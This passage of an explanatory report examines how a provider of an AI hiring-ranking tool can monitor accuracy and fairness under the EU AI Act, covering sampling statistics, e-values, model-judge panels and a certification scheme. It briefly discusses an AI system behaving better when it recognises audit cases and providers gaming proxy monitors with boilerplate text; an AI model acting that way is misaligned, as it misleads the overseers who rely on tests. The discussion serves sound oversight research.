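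Paul and Nandy recommend deriving robustness thresholds from the provider's documented baseline and a floor based on the state of the art, and recording the reasons with each result. Without the floor, a provider with a poor tool could set a low standard based on that tool's own performance. If comparable tools misrank 3% of applicants, a provider that declares a limit of 10% will struggle to justify that level as "appropriate".

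This arrangement gives providers a reason to declare a low error rate, which helps sell the tool, and a reason to declare a high one, which is harder to exceed. A provider that measures 4% but declares 8% can let the tool's error rate double before it exceeds the declared rate. Buyers could respond by choosing a rival with a lower declared rate, but only if the rates are comparable. One provider may count rankings that experts reject as errors, while another may count new staff who fail probation.

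Providers also have a reason to measure little, since a breach that nobody measures has no consequences. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents an economic model of this incentive. A vendor chooses how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor pays a penalty only if harm occurs and evidence of it emerges. In the model's equilibrium, the vendor makes its system exactly as auditable as buyers or certifiers demand. Customers who would find it costly to switch vendors monitor less, because they can do little with what they find, and the vendor then spends less on preventing harm.

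In their worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With locked-in customers and no independent audits, it falls only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real markets. But the assumptions fit internal control fairly well, since the ranking tool's provider holds most of the evidence about its own errors. An authority that occasionally tested a sample itself would change the provider's incentives more than one that demanded longer documents.

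### Right answers that come late or never

To calculate an error rate, the provider needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each application. Job performance is the most convincing evidence, but someone who applies in March may not finish probation until the end of September. If accuracy fell in March, the tool would rank about 140,000 applications before the first probation results showed the decline.

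Employers do not hire most applicants, so the outcome needed to check a prediction about them is never observed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms that screen CVs, had this problem because its archival data covered the demographics of all applicants but the hiring outcomes of only those who were interviewed.

This can leave the error rate very uncertain. Suppose the tool rates 100 of an employer's 1,000 applicants as suitable, the employer hires those 100, and ten turn out to be unsuited to the job. If the 900 rejected applicants were all unsuitable, the tool made 10 errors, a rate of 1%. If all 900 would have done well, it made 910 errors, a rate of 91%. The employer's records are consistent with any rate from 1% to 91%.

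Analysts can narrow this range with assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates of accuracy and fairness under two assumptions: among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to how well they would have done, and every kind of applicant has some chance of selection. Both are doubtful in recruitment, because recruiters notice things that the records omit and an employer may never hire anyone from the bottom half of the ranking. Analysts can also train a second model to predict how rejected applicants would have performed, but its training data covers only people whom employers accepted.

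Expert review avoids much of this problem because reviewers can judge both high- and low-ranked applicants within days. However, it measures agreement with reviewers who see applicants' CVs, not their work. The provider can test the reviewers' judgment by checking whether the new staff they rated highly pass probation more often. It could also ask a few employers to interview some low-ranked applicants chosen at random. Even ten such interviews a month would provide some direct evidence about these applicants, which the provider would otherwise lack.

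### When a proxy moves and accuracy does not

While it waits for ground truth, the provider can monitor proxies, which are quantities it can measure immediately and hopes will correlate with accuracy. The most obvious proxy is the number of complaints, but it can mislead. Complaints may triple after employers add a notice about AI to their application forms, even though the tool is as accurate as before. They may also stay flat while the tool gets worse, because applicants cannot see their rankings.

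Input drift is a more systematic proxy. The provider can track it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Paul and Nandy's scheme uses this measure for shifts in a system's outputs over a rolling 24-hour window, but it can also compare inputs. For inputs that fall into categories, the formula is:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of current inputs in category i, qᵢ is its share in the reference data, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In the ranking tool's test data, 5% of applicants had a gap in their work history and 95% did not. If the shares are now 20% and 80%:

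D = 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.95) ≈ 0.277 − 0.137 = 0.14

The monitoring plan has to specify which distribution is the reference, since swapping the two gives 0.09. It also has to specify the categories, because drift in an untracked characteristic will not affect D. The formula does not set an alarm level, so the provider must choose one.

Three cases show how loosely D can be related to accuracy:

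| What happens | D | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a gap rise from 5% to 20% of applicants | 0.14 | Rises from 4.0% to about 5.7% |
| Applications sent by phone rise from 40% to 80%, and the tool handles them equally well | 0.33 | Stays at 4.0% |
| Employers install self-checkouts, so the job needs different skills, but the same kinds of people apply | 0 | Rises from 4.0% to 7.0% |

The largest drift in the table is harmless, and the worst decline occurs without any input drift. In the third case, the relationship between an application and its correct ranking has changed, which can't be detected by measuring inputs alone. It therefore makes sense to review more applications when inputs drift, but a lack of drift is a poor reason to review fewer.

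### Two fairness measures for the same month

Only some fairness measures need ground truth. One common measure that does not is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most selected group. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule"), but the AI Act contains no such threshold. Another common measure, equal opportunity, compares the shares of suitable applicants that the tool selects from each group, so it needs ground truth about who is suitable.

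Suppose the ranking tool's provider reviews 2,000 applications from one month and divides them by age:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,600 | 400 |
| Suitable, according to reviewers | 800 | 100 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 800 | 100 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 768 | 96 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 25% |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 96% | 96% |

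The impact ratio for older applicants is 25% ÷ 50% = 0.5, far below 0.8. But the tool finds 96% of the suitable applicants in both groups, so the groups do not differ on equal opportunity. The overall error rate is 3.6%, within the provider's limit.

The measures give different results because the reviewers rated half of the younger applicants as suitable but only a quarter of the older ones. To equalise the selection rates by shortlisting more older people, the tool would have to add 100 of them, at least 96 of whom the reviewers considered unsuitable. But the ratings themselves may be unfair. Suppose the reviewers marked people down for refusing Saturday shifts, and older applicants refused more often. The employer would have to justify that requirement under discrimination law, but the equal opportunity measure doesn't test whether it is justified.

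The provider should report both selection rates and equal opportunity. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selection rates need no labels, so analysts can estimate them even when outcomes are missing. But they don't show which rejected candidates were suitable. Equal opportunity takes suitability into account, but measuring it requires ground truth that is often missing in recruitment.

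Pooling the data can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers that screened applicants using online games from one vendor, pymetrics. Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Earlier research by the vendor had also found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny. But when the paper examined positions separately, it found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, after correcting for the large number of comparisons. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

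The vendor's aggregate figure was correct, but an applicant for one of the affected positions would have learned nothing from it. The ranking tool's provider should therefore calculate its fairness measures for each employer as well as for all 12 together, even though the employer-level figures will be noisier because the samples are smaller.

### GOVLLM's panel of model judges

Language models add another difficulty because their output is free text. Suppose the ranking tool uses one to write the recruiter a short explanation of each ranking. There is no single correct explanation, and experts would need 1,000 hours a month to read all 20,000 at three minutes each.

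GOVLLM, the open-source program presented in *Who judges the judges?* in May 2026, gives this work to other language models. The operator chooses criteria such as transparency, privacy and human oversight, and assigns a judge model to each. The test version breaks each criterion into four yes-or-no questions. For human oversight, the judge must decide whether a response:

- recommends human validation before a high-impact decision;
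- presents its conclusions as final;
- gives enough reasons for a person to review it;
- recommends an irreversible step without a human check.

Each criterion receives a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the explanations score 1.0 for transparency (weight 0.5), 1.0 for privacy (weight 0.3) and 0.25 for human oversight (weight 0.2). The weighted total is 0.85. GOVLLM also lets the operator set a minimum for each criterion, so that high scores on some don't hide a low score on another. With a minimum of 0.5 for oversight, the program would stop sending requests to the model that wrote these explanations, despite the high total. A person must approve each model before it enters production, and GOVLLM can quarantine a model automatically if its score falls.

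GOVLLM can also have several judges score the same response and refer it to a person if their scores vary too much. This treats disagreement as a sign of legal uncertainty, which is sensible but still untested. In live use, however, each criterion has only one judge, so the operator sees disagreement only by running a separate comparison.

The test used 49 prompts and responses covering five criteria, with an answer key based on regulators' decisions and guidance. Four models judged every case with the questions in three different orders. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so no data had to leave the operator's premises.

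| Judge | Agreement with the key, original order | Average over three orders |
|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Panel with the best judge for each criterion | Not reported | 72.6% |

mistral:7b did barely better than the roughly 50% expected by chance, although its stated reasons matched its scores 93% of the time. Reordering the questions cut phi4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, even though the responses had not changed. A monitor with this flaw could report a fall in compliance when only the order of the questions had changed.

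The specialised panel's lead of 3.5 percentage points over the best single judge is weak evidence for specialisation. The author picked the best judge for each criterion and scored the panel on the same 49 cases, which favours the panel. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error for each is between 15 and 30 points, so some of the judges picked may have been lucky. The author also wrote the questions and the answer key without outside experts. The results are a good reason to test any model judge before relying on it, but we can infer little from them about how well a much larger model would do.

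### How far stronger judges agree with experts

Larger models have done better, at least on documents. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) generated 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some of them for hiring. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt's compliance with one article of the AI Act on a scale from 1 to 5, and ten language models did the same. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 against the median human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its ratings were within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts.

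That is an impressive result for a model that newer ones have overtaken. But some models were much too lenient, with o3 mini rating 54% of the excerpts above the human median and only 2% below it. The task was also easier than live monitoring in one respect, because each model received a document written to demonstrate compliance with a single article. Even excellent documentation does not show that a provider's tool ranks people correctly.

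The evidence on legal reasoning is less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three recent models rate GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did, but their ratings of thoroughness correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not validity". For GOVLLM, this means that a panel can agree on a wrong rating because its members share a blind spot, and disagreement will not reveal that error.

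The correlations were weak partly because the students gave mostly high marks, which left little variation for the models to match, and because the students agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict. When judging only whether a required step of the analysis was present, the models matched the students 96% to 98% of the time, though nearly every analysis contained every step.

Two other studies suggest that the result depends on what the judge has to assess. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge's grades fell within the range of grades given by humans, who often differed widely. Agreement was highest on clearly structured criteria. But GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge, passed the comparison with one expert's reference grades only for answers written by people, and failed it for answers written by models. This is worrying for a compliance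 monitor, which would be grading model-written text.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested a judge on rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Two in-house experts reviewed its assessments and agreed with them 74% and 71% of the time. Seeing the judge's assessments, instead of grading the answers from scratch, may have made the experts more likely to agree.

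These results support using model judges for narrow questions with visible answers, such as whether an explanation mentions the applicant's work history. They give much less support for asking a model judge whether an explanation makes human oversight "effective". The provider should test its judge on its own tool's explanations, because a good score on court cases or shipping rules may not carry over.

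### The case for automated monitors

Automated monitors can check every output, apply the same test each day and leave a dated record. Paul and Nandy compared their software with a manual expert audit of two systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The software reproduced all of the audit's findings, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75% less labour. The sample is small, and the comparison cannot reveal anything that both the software and the auditors missed. But many compliance checks are repetitive, and automating them can give a small provider more time for questions that need judgment.

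Automation can also speed up the response to a measurement. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes controls that compare a metric with a threshold and then log the result, send a warning or halt the process. The ranking tool's provider might halt a release that fails its accuracy test but only warn of input drift, because drift can be harmless.

The main objection to these monitors is that they measure a proxy for what the law requires. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the tool, but one of GOVLLM's questions is whether a response recommends human validation. The provider could instruct its model to end every explanation with "A recruiter should review this ranking before any decision". Every explanation would then pass that question, even if no recruiter did anything differently. This could happen without any dishonesty, because engineers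 who see a low score will naturally look for the quickest way to raise it. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to please a model assessor.

*Who judges the judges?* accepts part of this objection and calls its scores "a statistical estimate, not a legal determination". Expert reviews and probation results are proxies too, and the law still requires the provider to monitor something. But a monitor that the provider can configure and optimise against needs more checking than an outcome the provider does not control.

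The provider can check its monitor by having experts read a random sample of explanations, including ones that the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 95% of explanations and experts reject 12 of every 100 that it passed. About 84% of all explanations then satisfy both the judge and the experts. Even if the experts would accept everything that the judge failed, they would accept at most 89% of all explanations, before allowing for sampling error. If the provider reported 95% to an authority, that figure would measure only how often the judge passed its explanations.

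## Setting sample sizes and alarm thresholds

Experts cannot judge all 20,000 rankings that the ranking tool produces each month, so the provider has to estimate the error rate from a sample. It must decide how many rankings the experts should judge and how many errors should trigger an investigation. The Act sets neither number. In the calculations below, samples are random and an error is a ranking that the experts reject.

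### The smallest sample that supports a 5% limit

Suppose the reviewers find no errors. If the tool's true error rate were exactly 5%, each ranking would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of n right rankings in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The provider needs a sample large enough to make such a run unlikely. By the usual convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

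The smallest sample is therefore 59 rankings, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. A provider that finds no errors in 59 rankings can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The confidence level describes the test, which a tool with an error rate of 5% or more would pass less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this tool has a 95% chance of complying. With only 20 error-free rankings, the provider could claim at the same confidence level only that the error rate is below 14%.

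This test fails most good tools. One with a true error rate of 2%, far better than the limit, gets through 59 rankings without an error only about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30). With a larger sample, the provider can allow some errors and still make the same claim:

| Rankings reviewed | Most errors allowed | Chance that a 2% tool passes | Chance that a 4% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 9% |
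| 93 | 1 | 44% | 11% |
| 400 | 12 | 94% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 83 | Almost 100% | 66% |

The provider's test in January 2028 found 80 errors in 2,000 rankings. That supports its claim, but 84 errors would have been too many. The closer a tool's true error rate is to the limit, the larger the sample the provider needs to show that the rate is below it. A tool with a true error rate of 4% would need a sample of roughly 3,700 rankings, nearly a fifth of a month's total, to have a 90% chance of passing.

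A provider that reviews 400 rankings a month therefore can't expect to prove compliance every month, but it can test whether the month's errors are evidence of a breach. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 5% produces 28 or more errors in 400 rankings about 4.8% of the time, so 28 is a reasonable alarm level for a single test. Twelve errors or fewer support the claim that the tool complies. A count from 13 to 27 is inconclusive, and even a compliant tool with a true error rate of 4% will average 16 errors, which is within that range.

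### Small groups need their own samples

Fifty-nine error-free cases can also support a claim about one group of applicants, but all 59 must come from that group. If the group makes up 1% of applicants and the provider samples from all applicants, it needs about 59 ÷ 0.01 = 5,900 cases.

The provider can avoid most of this work if it can identify the group in advance. A group that makes up 1% of applicants has about 200 members a month, so the provider could review 59 of them. That works for people with a gap in their work history, but for groups defined by ethnicity or disability, usually only employers that hold the data could select the sample.

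Checking many groups increases the required sample size further, because each test has a chance of passing a group that it should fail. To keep the overall chance at 5% across 20 groups, the provider can divide it equally, allowing 0.25% per group. It then needs 117 error-free cases per group instead of 59.

Small samples also make versions hard to compare. When the provider retrained the tool, errors among 100 people with a gap rose from 15 to 20. A tool whose true error rate stayed at 15% would still produce 20 or more errors about 11% of the time, so the rise is weak evidence that the tool got worse. A release rule that blocks any version with more than 15 errors per 100 would block that unchanged tool 43% of the time. A larger sample would barely help, because the limit equals the tool's true rate. The provider would have to improve the tool for this group or openly accept that releases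 will often be blocked.

### Why repeated checks mislead

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable once. If the provider runs 52 independent weekly tests at that level on a tool that has not got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

On average it would see between two and three. The opposite mistake is as easy to make and more tempting. A provider whose tool has an error rate exactly at the limit could keep drawing samples of 59 until one contained no errors. Within 14 attempts, it would have an even chance of getting a "pass" to put in its file.

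The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among all the tests and leaves about 0.1% for each week. This controls false alarms over the year but makes each weekly test much less sensitive. The provider must also fix the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a tool it may sell for ten years.

Official guidance barely covers sample sizes and alarm thresholds. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding monitoring guide that each indicator have an acceptable range. It gives 0% to 10% as an example for the error rate but does not specify a sample size. The sample size matters because a single error in ten reviewed cases would reach the top of that range, whereas a 9% error rate measured on 10,000 cases would be very precise. The agency's accuracy guide (AESIA, 2025) lists significance tests and the Bonferroni correction,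 but its worked example uses them to compare models during development.

AESIA's monitoring guide also describes a promotion tool that scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in successive tests, and warns that its users could overlook the downward trend. The guide sensibly advises keeping a history of results. But if each test covered 500 cases, those scores would correspond to one, two and four errors, and the differences could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 cases per test, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the decline.

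### Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the analyst fixes the sample size or stopping rule before seeing the data. A provider that wants to check results as often as it likes can use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that these sequences therefore remain valid under continuous monitoring.

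A related method tracks an e-value, which is like a bettor's current wealth. The bettor starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the tool's error rate is above 5%, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the bettor can't expect a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the €1 grows to €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The provider therefore raises an alarm when the e-value reaches 20. For a false-alarm probability of at most α, the alarm level is 1/α.

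The provider has to choose what size of decline to bet on. Paul and Nandy ask providers to declare a maximum tolerable degradation, which could supply this number. Suppose the ranking tool's provider most wants to detect a rise to 7%. Each reviewed ranking then multiplies the e-value by the probability of that result at 7% divided by its probability at 5%:

- wrong ranking: 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4
- right ranking: 0.93 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.979

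With 28 errors among 400 rankings, the month's factor is 1.4²⁸ × (0.93 ÷ 0.95)³⁷² ≈ 4.5. Three bad months might look like this:

| Month | Errors in 400 rankings | Month's factor | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 26 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 28 | 4.5 | 45 |

The e-value passes 20 in the third month. An ordinary monthly test would have raised the alarm in the first, since 28 errors is exactly its alarm level. But that test would have about a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm if it were repeated for a year on a tool at the 5% limit. The e-value keeps this risk to 5% over the tool's life.

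The provider can turn e-values into a confidence sequence by running one such bet against every possible error rate and keeping the rates whose e-value is still below 20. There are also ready-made formulas, though some are very wasteful. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, uses one that is simple enough for a spreadsheet. After n cases, the interval extends this far on each side of the measured rate:

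b = √(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 2,000 cases, b is about 7 percentage points, so if the measured rate is 4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 11%. An ordinary interval would extend less than one point each way. The interval here is wider partly because it must stay valid under continuous checking, and partly because the formula doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. The methods in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) give intervals that narrow about as fast as ordinary ones, apart from logarithmic factors, so a provider should compare several methods before concluding that it needs a huge sample.

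Few monitoring tools seem to use these methods yet. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a monitoring scheme for risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late. The paper describes repeated threshold checks as a multiple-testing problem and presents e-values as the solution, but its evaluation uses simple thresholds.

### False alarms against delay

An e-value that starts on the day of sale becomes almost unable to react after a long good record, because every good month lowers it. After six months with 16 errors each, the ranking tool's e-value would be about 0.00000006. If the error rate then jumped to 7%, the e-value would take around 13 months to climb to 20.

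To avoid this, the provider can start a new e-value every month, keep the old ones running and raise the alarm when any of them reaches 20. This weakens the guarantee, because if new e-values keep being added, one will eventually reach 20 by chance. The provider can then limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) gives such a guarantee for monthly checks on credit-risk models. Under its rule, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, or at least 20 months when α is 0.05.

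The same bound of 20 months holds for the ranking tool if its true rate stays at or below 5%. A higher alarm level brings fewer false alarms but slower detection. When the true rate is 7%, each reviewed ranking adds on average about 0.00376 to the logarithm of the e-value:

0.07 × ln 1.4 + 0.93 × ln(0.93 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.00376

Reaching 20 therefore takes ln 20 ÷ 0.00376 ≈ 800 reviews. The table compares three designs and shows how many extra people the tool misranks before the alarm when its error rate rises from 4% to 7%.

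| Alarm level | Reviews a month | Mean time to a false alarm | Approximate delay | Extra people misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | At least 20 months | 2 months | 1,200 |
| 120 | 400 | At least 10 years | 3.2 months | 1,900 |
| 120 | 1,000 | At least 10 years | 1.3 months | 760 |

The second design spares the provider some pointless investigations but leaves about 700 more applicants misranked than the first. Only a larger sample improves both figures. The provider pays for false alarms and extra reviews, while late alarms harm applicants, so an authority should closely examine a plan with few reviews and a high alarm level.

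Large declines in performance are much easier to detect. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the e-value would reach 20 after about 210 reviews. A provider can reasonably promise to detect a jump that large within weeks, but should not promise the same for a rise from 4% to 5.5%.

### deVadoss's error rate with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, builds these methods into a scheme for regulating AI. Its starting point is that a benchmark score describes a model, whereas a legal duty concerns a model in use, along with its prompts, its tools and whatever takes over when it fails. For such a system, deVadoss defines conformance as a failure rate below a limit, at a stated confidence level, within a declared scope and until a declared expiry. A claim for the ranking tool would specify:

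- the exact version and settings, which a digital fingerprint identifies;
- the expected mix of cases, such as 5% of applicants with a gap in their work history and 95% without;
- the limit on the error rate, here 5%;
- one confidence level for the initial audit and another for monitoring;
- the expiry, counted in cases, for instance after 240,000 rankings;
- the fallback, such as recruiters sorting applications by hand;
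- the operating rules that the tool may follow.

The claim ends and the fallback takes over if monitoring raises an alarm, the fingerprint no longer matches, or the claim expires. deVadoss has the "deployer" file the claim, but under the AI Act this would more naturally be the provider's job.

The paper then examines how companies might game such a claim and proposes five mechanisms, with a simulation of each. deVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the mathematical results, used only synthetic data, and tested no language model or production system. The simulations show how large the effects are under the paper's assumptions, but not whether the scheme would work in practice.

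**Misdeclared conditions.** The audit draws cases from the declared mix, so a provider can improve its result by declaring an easier mix. If 20% of applicants have a gap but the ranking tool's provider declares 5%, the error rate expected in the audit falls from 5.7% to 4.0%. deVadoss would compare the declared mix with real traffic and charge a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by a weight the regulator chooses. Here the sum is (0.05 − 0.20)² + (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.045.

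No finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice in general, because the gain from a very small lie is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square. A heavy penalty can still limit how much failure a company conceals by lying. In 500 simulated cases without a penalty, declaring the true mix was the company's best choice only 2.4% of the time, and a system over the limit had a 46% chance of passing its audit. With a penalty weight of ten times the certificate's value, that chance fell to 0.2%, the same as under honest declarations.

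However, the formula penalises an honest forecasting error as heavily as a lie. A provider that honestly expected 5% of applicants to have a gap would incur the same penalty if a recession raised the share to 20%. deVadoss recognises but does not resolve a version of this problem, in which a system's own effects change the cases it receives. Recruitment is a likely example, because applicants adapt their CVs to the tools that rank them.

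An AI system may behave better in a test than in use if it can detect the test. deVadoss therefore draws the audit cases from live traffic. Before the cases arrive, the auditor selects a random set of them and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it. After experts have judged the selected cases, the auditor reveals the list to show that nobody changed it.

In the simulation, an audit of 400 cases tests a system with a true failure rate of 6% against a limit of 5%. The system fails 60% less often on cases that it recognises as tests. It passes 74% of the time if it recognises all of them and 8.7% of the time if it recognises half. It passes a sealed audit 0.2% of the time. A regulator can also use the sealed sample to score the auditor, by comparing the auditor's predicted failure rate with the rate measured on the sealed cases.

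An auditor could do this for the ranking tool by committing to a random selection of next month's applications. But the scheme fails if the company controls the experts who judge the cases, as it does under internal control. The simulations also leave out those experts' mistakes, which a larger sample can't correct. If reviewers marked 2% of the correct rankings as wrong and missed 10% of the wrong ones, a tool with a true error rate of 4% would appear to have an error rate of 5.5%.

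**Repeated certification.** A company that can retest whenever it likes will sooner or later get a bad system through. deVadoss compares three ways to budget for such errors over 24 successive certifications. One halves the permitted error probability each time. Another resets it to 5% for every test. The third, α-investing, gives the company a budget that shrinks when a system fails and grows when one passes. In the simulation, 70% of the systems had an acceptable failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the 5% limit:

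| Method | Runs with at least one wrong certificate | Acceptable systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
| Reset to 5% | 23% | 94% |
| α-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving soon becomes unworkable because the permitted probability gets so small that a system must make no errors in 400 cases, which a system with a 2% error rate manages about three times in 10,000. deVadoss presents α-investing as the way to keep certification going, because it limits the share of wrong certificates among all those issued, while resetting gives no guarantee over the whole series. Yet in this simulation the plain reset did slightly better on both measures in the table and on the share of wrong certificates. The advantage of α-investing is its guarantee, which would matter more if most submitted systems were bad. When the bad systems failed 8% of the time instead of 5%, all three methods caught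 nearly all of them.

deVadoss would also set one error budget for the whole company and let it divide the budget among its products. Otherwise the ranking tool's provider could split one product into 12, one for each employer, and get 12 fresh budgets.

**Failures in small groups.** Suppose a system fails on 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of all cases, and on 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, and it passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time even though the small group's rate is three times the 5% limit. It passes an audit of 1,600 cases almost every time, so a larger general sample makes the problem worse.

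deVadoss calculates that an audit drawing from all cases would need 31,200 of them to certify a group of this size separately. The figure is much higher than 5,900 because the audit is designed for 97.5% confidence and an 80% chance that a group with a 2% failure rate passes, which takes 312 cases from the group instead of 59. A regulator that wants to protect small groups should therefore require samples from each of them, as deVadoss recommends, or state plainly that the guarantee covers only the average.

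Incident counts normally include the AI system's failures but not the loss from working without it, so switching off a declining system always looks like an improvement if the fallback makes fewer errors. deVadoss simulates 2,000 cases in which the system's failure rate rises halfway through from 2% to 20%, while the fallback fails 1% of the time. The monitor detects the change after 55 cases on average, and switching to the fallback then reduces total failures from 220 to 41. But if each case handled by the fallback adds a loss equal to 0.20 of a failure, the total loss rises from 220 to 229. The break-even value is 0.19, the difference between the system's 20% failure rate after the decline and the fallback's 1%.

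With a smaller rise, to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of runs, with an average delay of 490 cases, and the break-even cost was about 0.07. The warning about incident counts is fair, but a regulator should be careful with the total because it combines different people's losses. Employers pay recruiters to sort applications by hand, while applicants are harmed by wrong rankings, so an employer might keep using a failing tool because it saves more than applicants lose.

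### Whether such a scheme fits the Act

Some of it fits the current wording. The "probabilistic thresholds" for testing in the European Commission's *Article 9* are better read as requiring both a limit on the error rate and a sample that can support the claim to meet it. They could also be read as only a limit, but a limit is of little use if the provider can claim to meet it on any number of cases. Article 9(8) concerns testing before sale, but Article 72 requires monitoring data that allow the provider to evaluate compliance. Twenty error-free rankings are not enough for that if the true error rate could be 14%, so an authority could already reject a monitoring plan that relies on them.

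The declared conditions and the expiry date have partial equivalents in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the system's expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, the system's expected lifetime and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. But the Act does not make the provider's declaration lapse when that lifetime ends. deVadoss criticises the Act for not specifying how long a claim of conformity holds. This criticism applies to the ranking tool but not to systems with a notified body's certificate, which does expire.

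deVadoss would also treat any change to the fingerprint as a substantial modification, even a new colour scheme or a change that the provider planned in its initial assessment. This conflicts with Article 3(23) of the Act, under which neither is a substantial modification.

Compulsory sealed audits would need new law. The nearest existing power is the notified body's option to retest a system under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, which does not provide for secretly selected live cases and does not apply to recruitment tools. A limited error budget for each company and penalties based on misdeclared conditions would also be new obligations.

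*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a different change, in which a public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. Software would calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to its internals, by measuring how often small random changes to an input make the model fail. On small aviation networks, where exact calculation is possible, the software's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. The method assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true. It would also fail to flag a tool that ranked people wrongly but consistently.

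They take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. If an authority set the limit, providers could not choose a lenient one. But testing alone would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to support the aviation figure, by the same calculation that gives 59 rankings. Aviation also relies on strict control of how engineers develop the software, and a numerical limit for AI would not replace the Act's other requirements.

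EU product law has set statistical rules before. *Directive 2009/142/EC*, on gas appliances, specified a sampling plan under which a batch with 0.5% to 1.5% defective appliances would pass 95% of the time. WELMEC's *Guide 8.10* (2018), from Europe's legal metrology authorities, covers statistical checks under Directive 2014/32/EU on measuring instruments. Recital 74 of the AI Act mentions the same directive in connection with measuring accuracy. These plans are for batches of manufactured goods, so an AI version would have to sample a system's decisions instead.

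A harmonised standard could set minimum sample sizes and confidence levels without an amendment to the Act, because these determine how a provider demonstrates the system's accuracy, not how accurate the system must be. Until then, the 12 employers could write much of deVadoss's claim into their contracts with the provider, including an expiry date and an annual sealed audit by reviewers the provider does not choose.

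## Arranging human oversight and testing whether it works

The provider's samples measure the ranking tool's errors before recruiters act on its rankings. At an error rate of 4%, the tool misranks 800 applicants a month. If recruiters follow the tool every time, all 800 errors go uncorrected. Article 14 relies on people to catch some of them.

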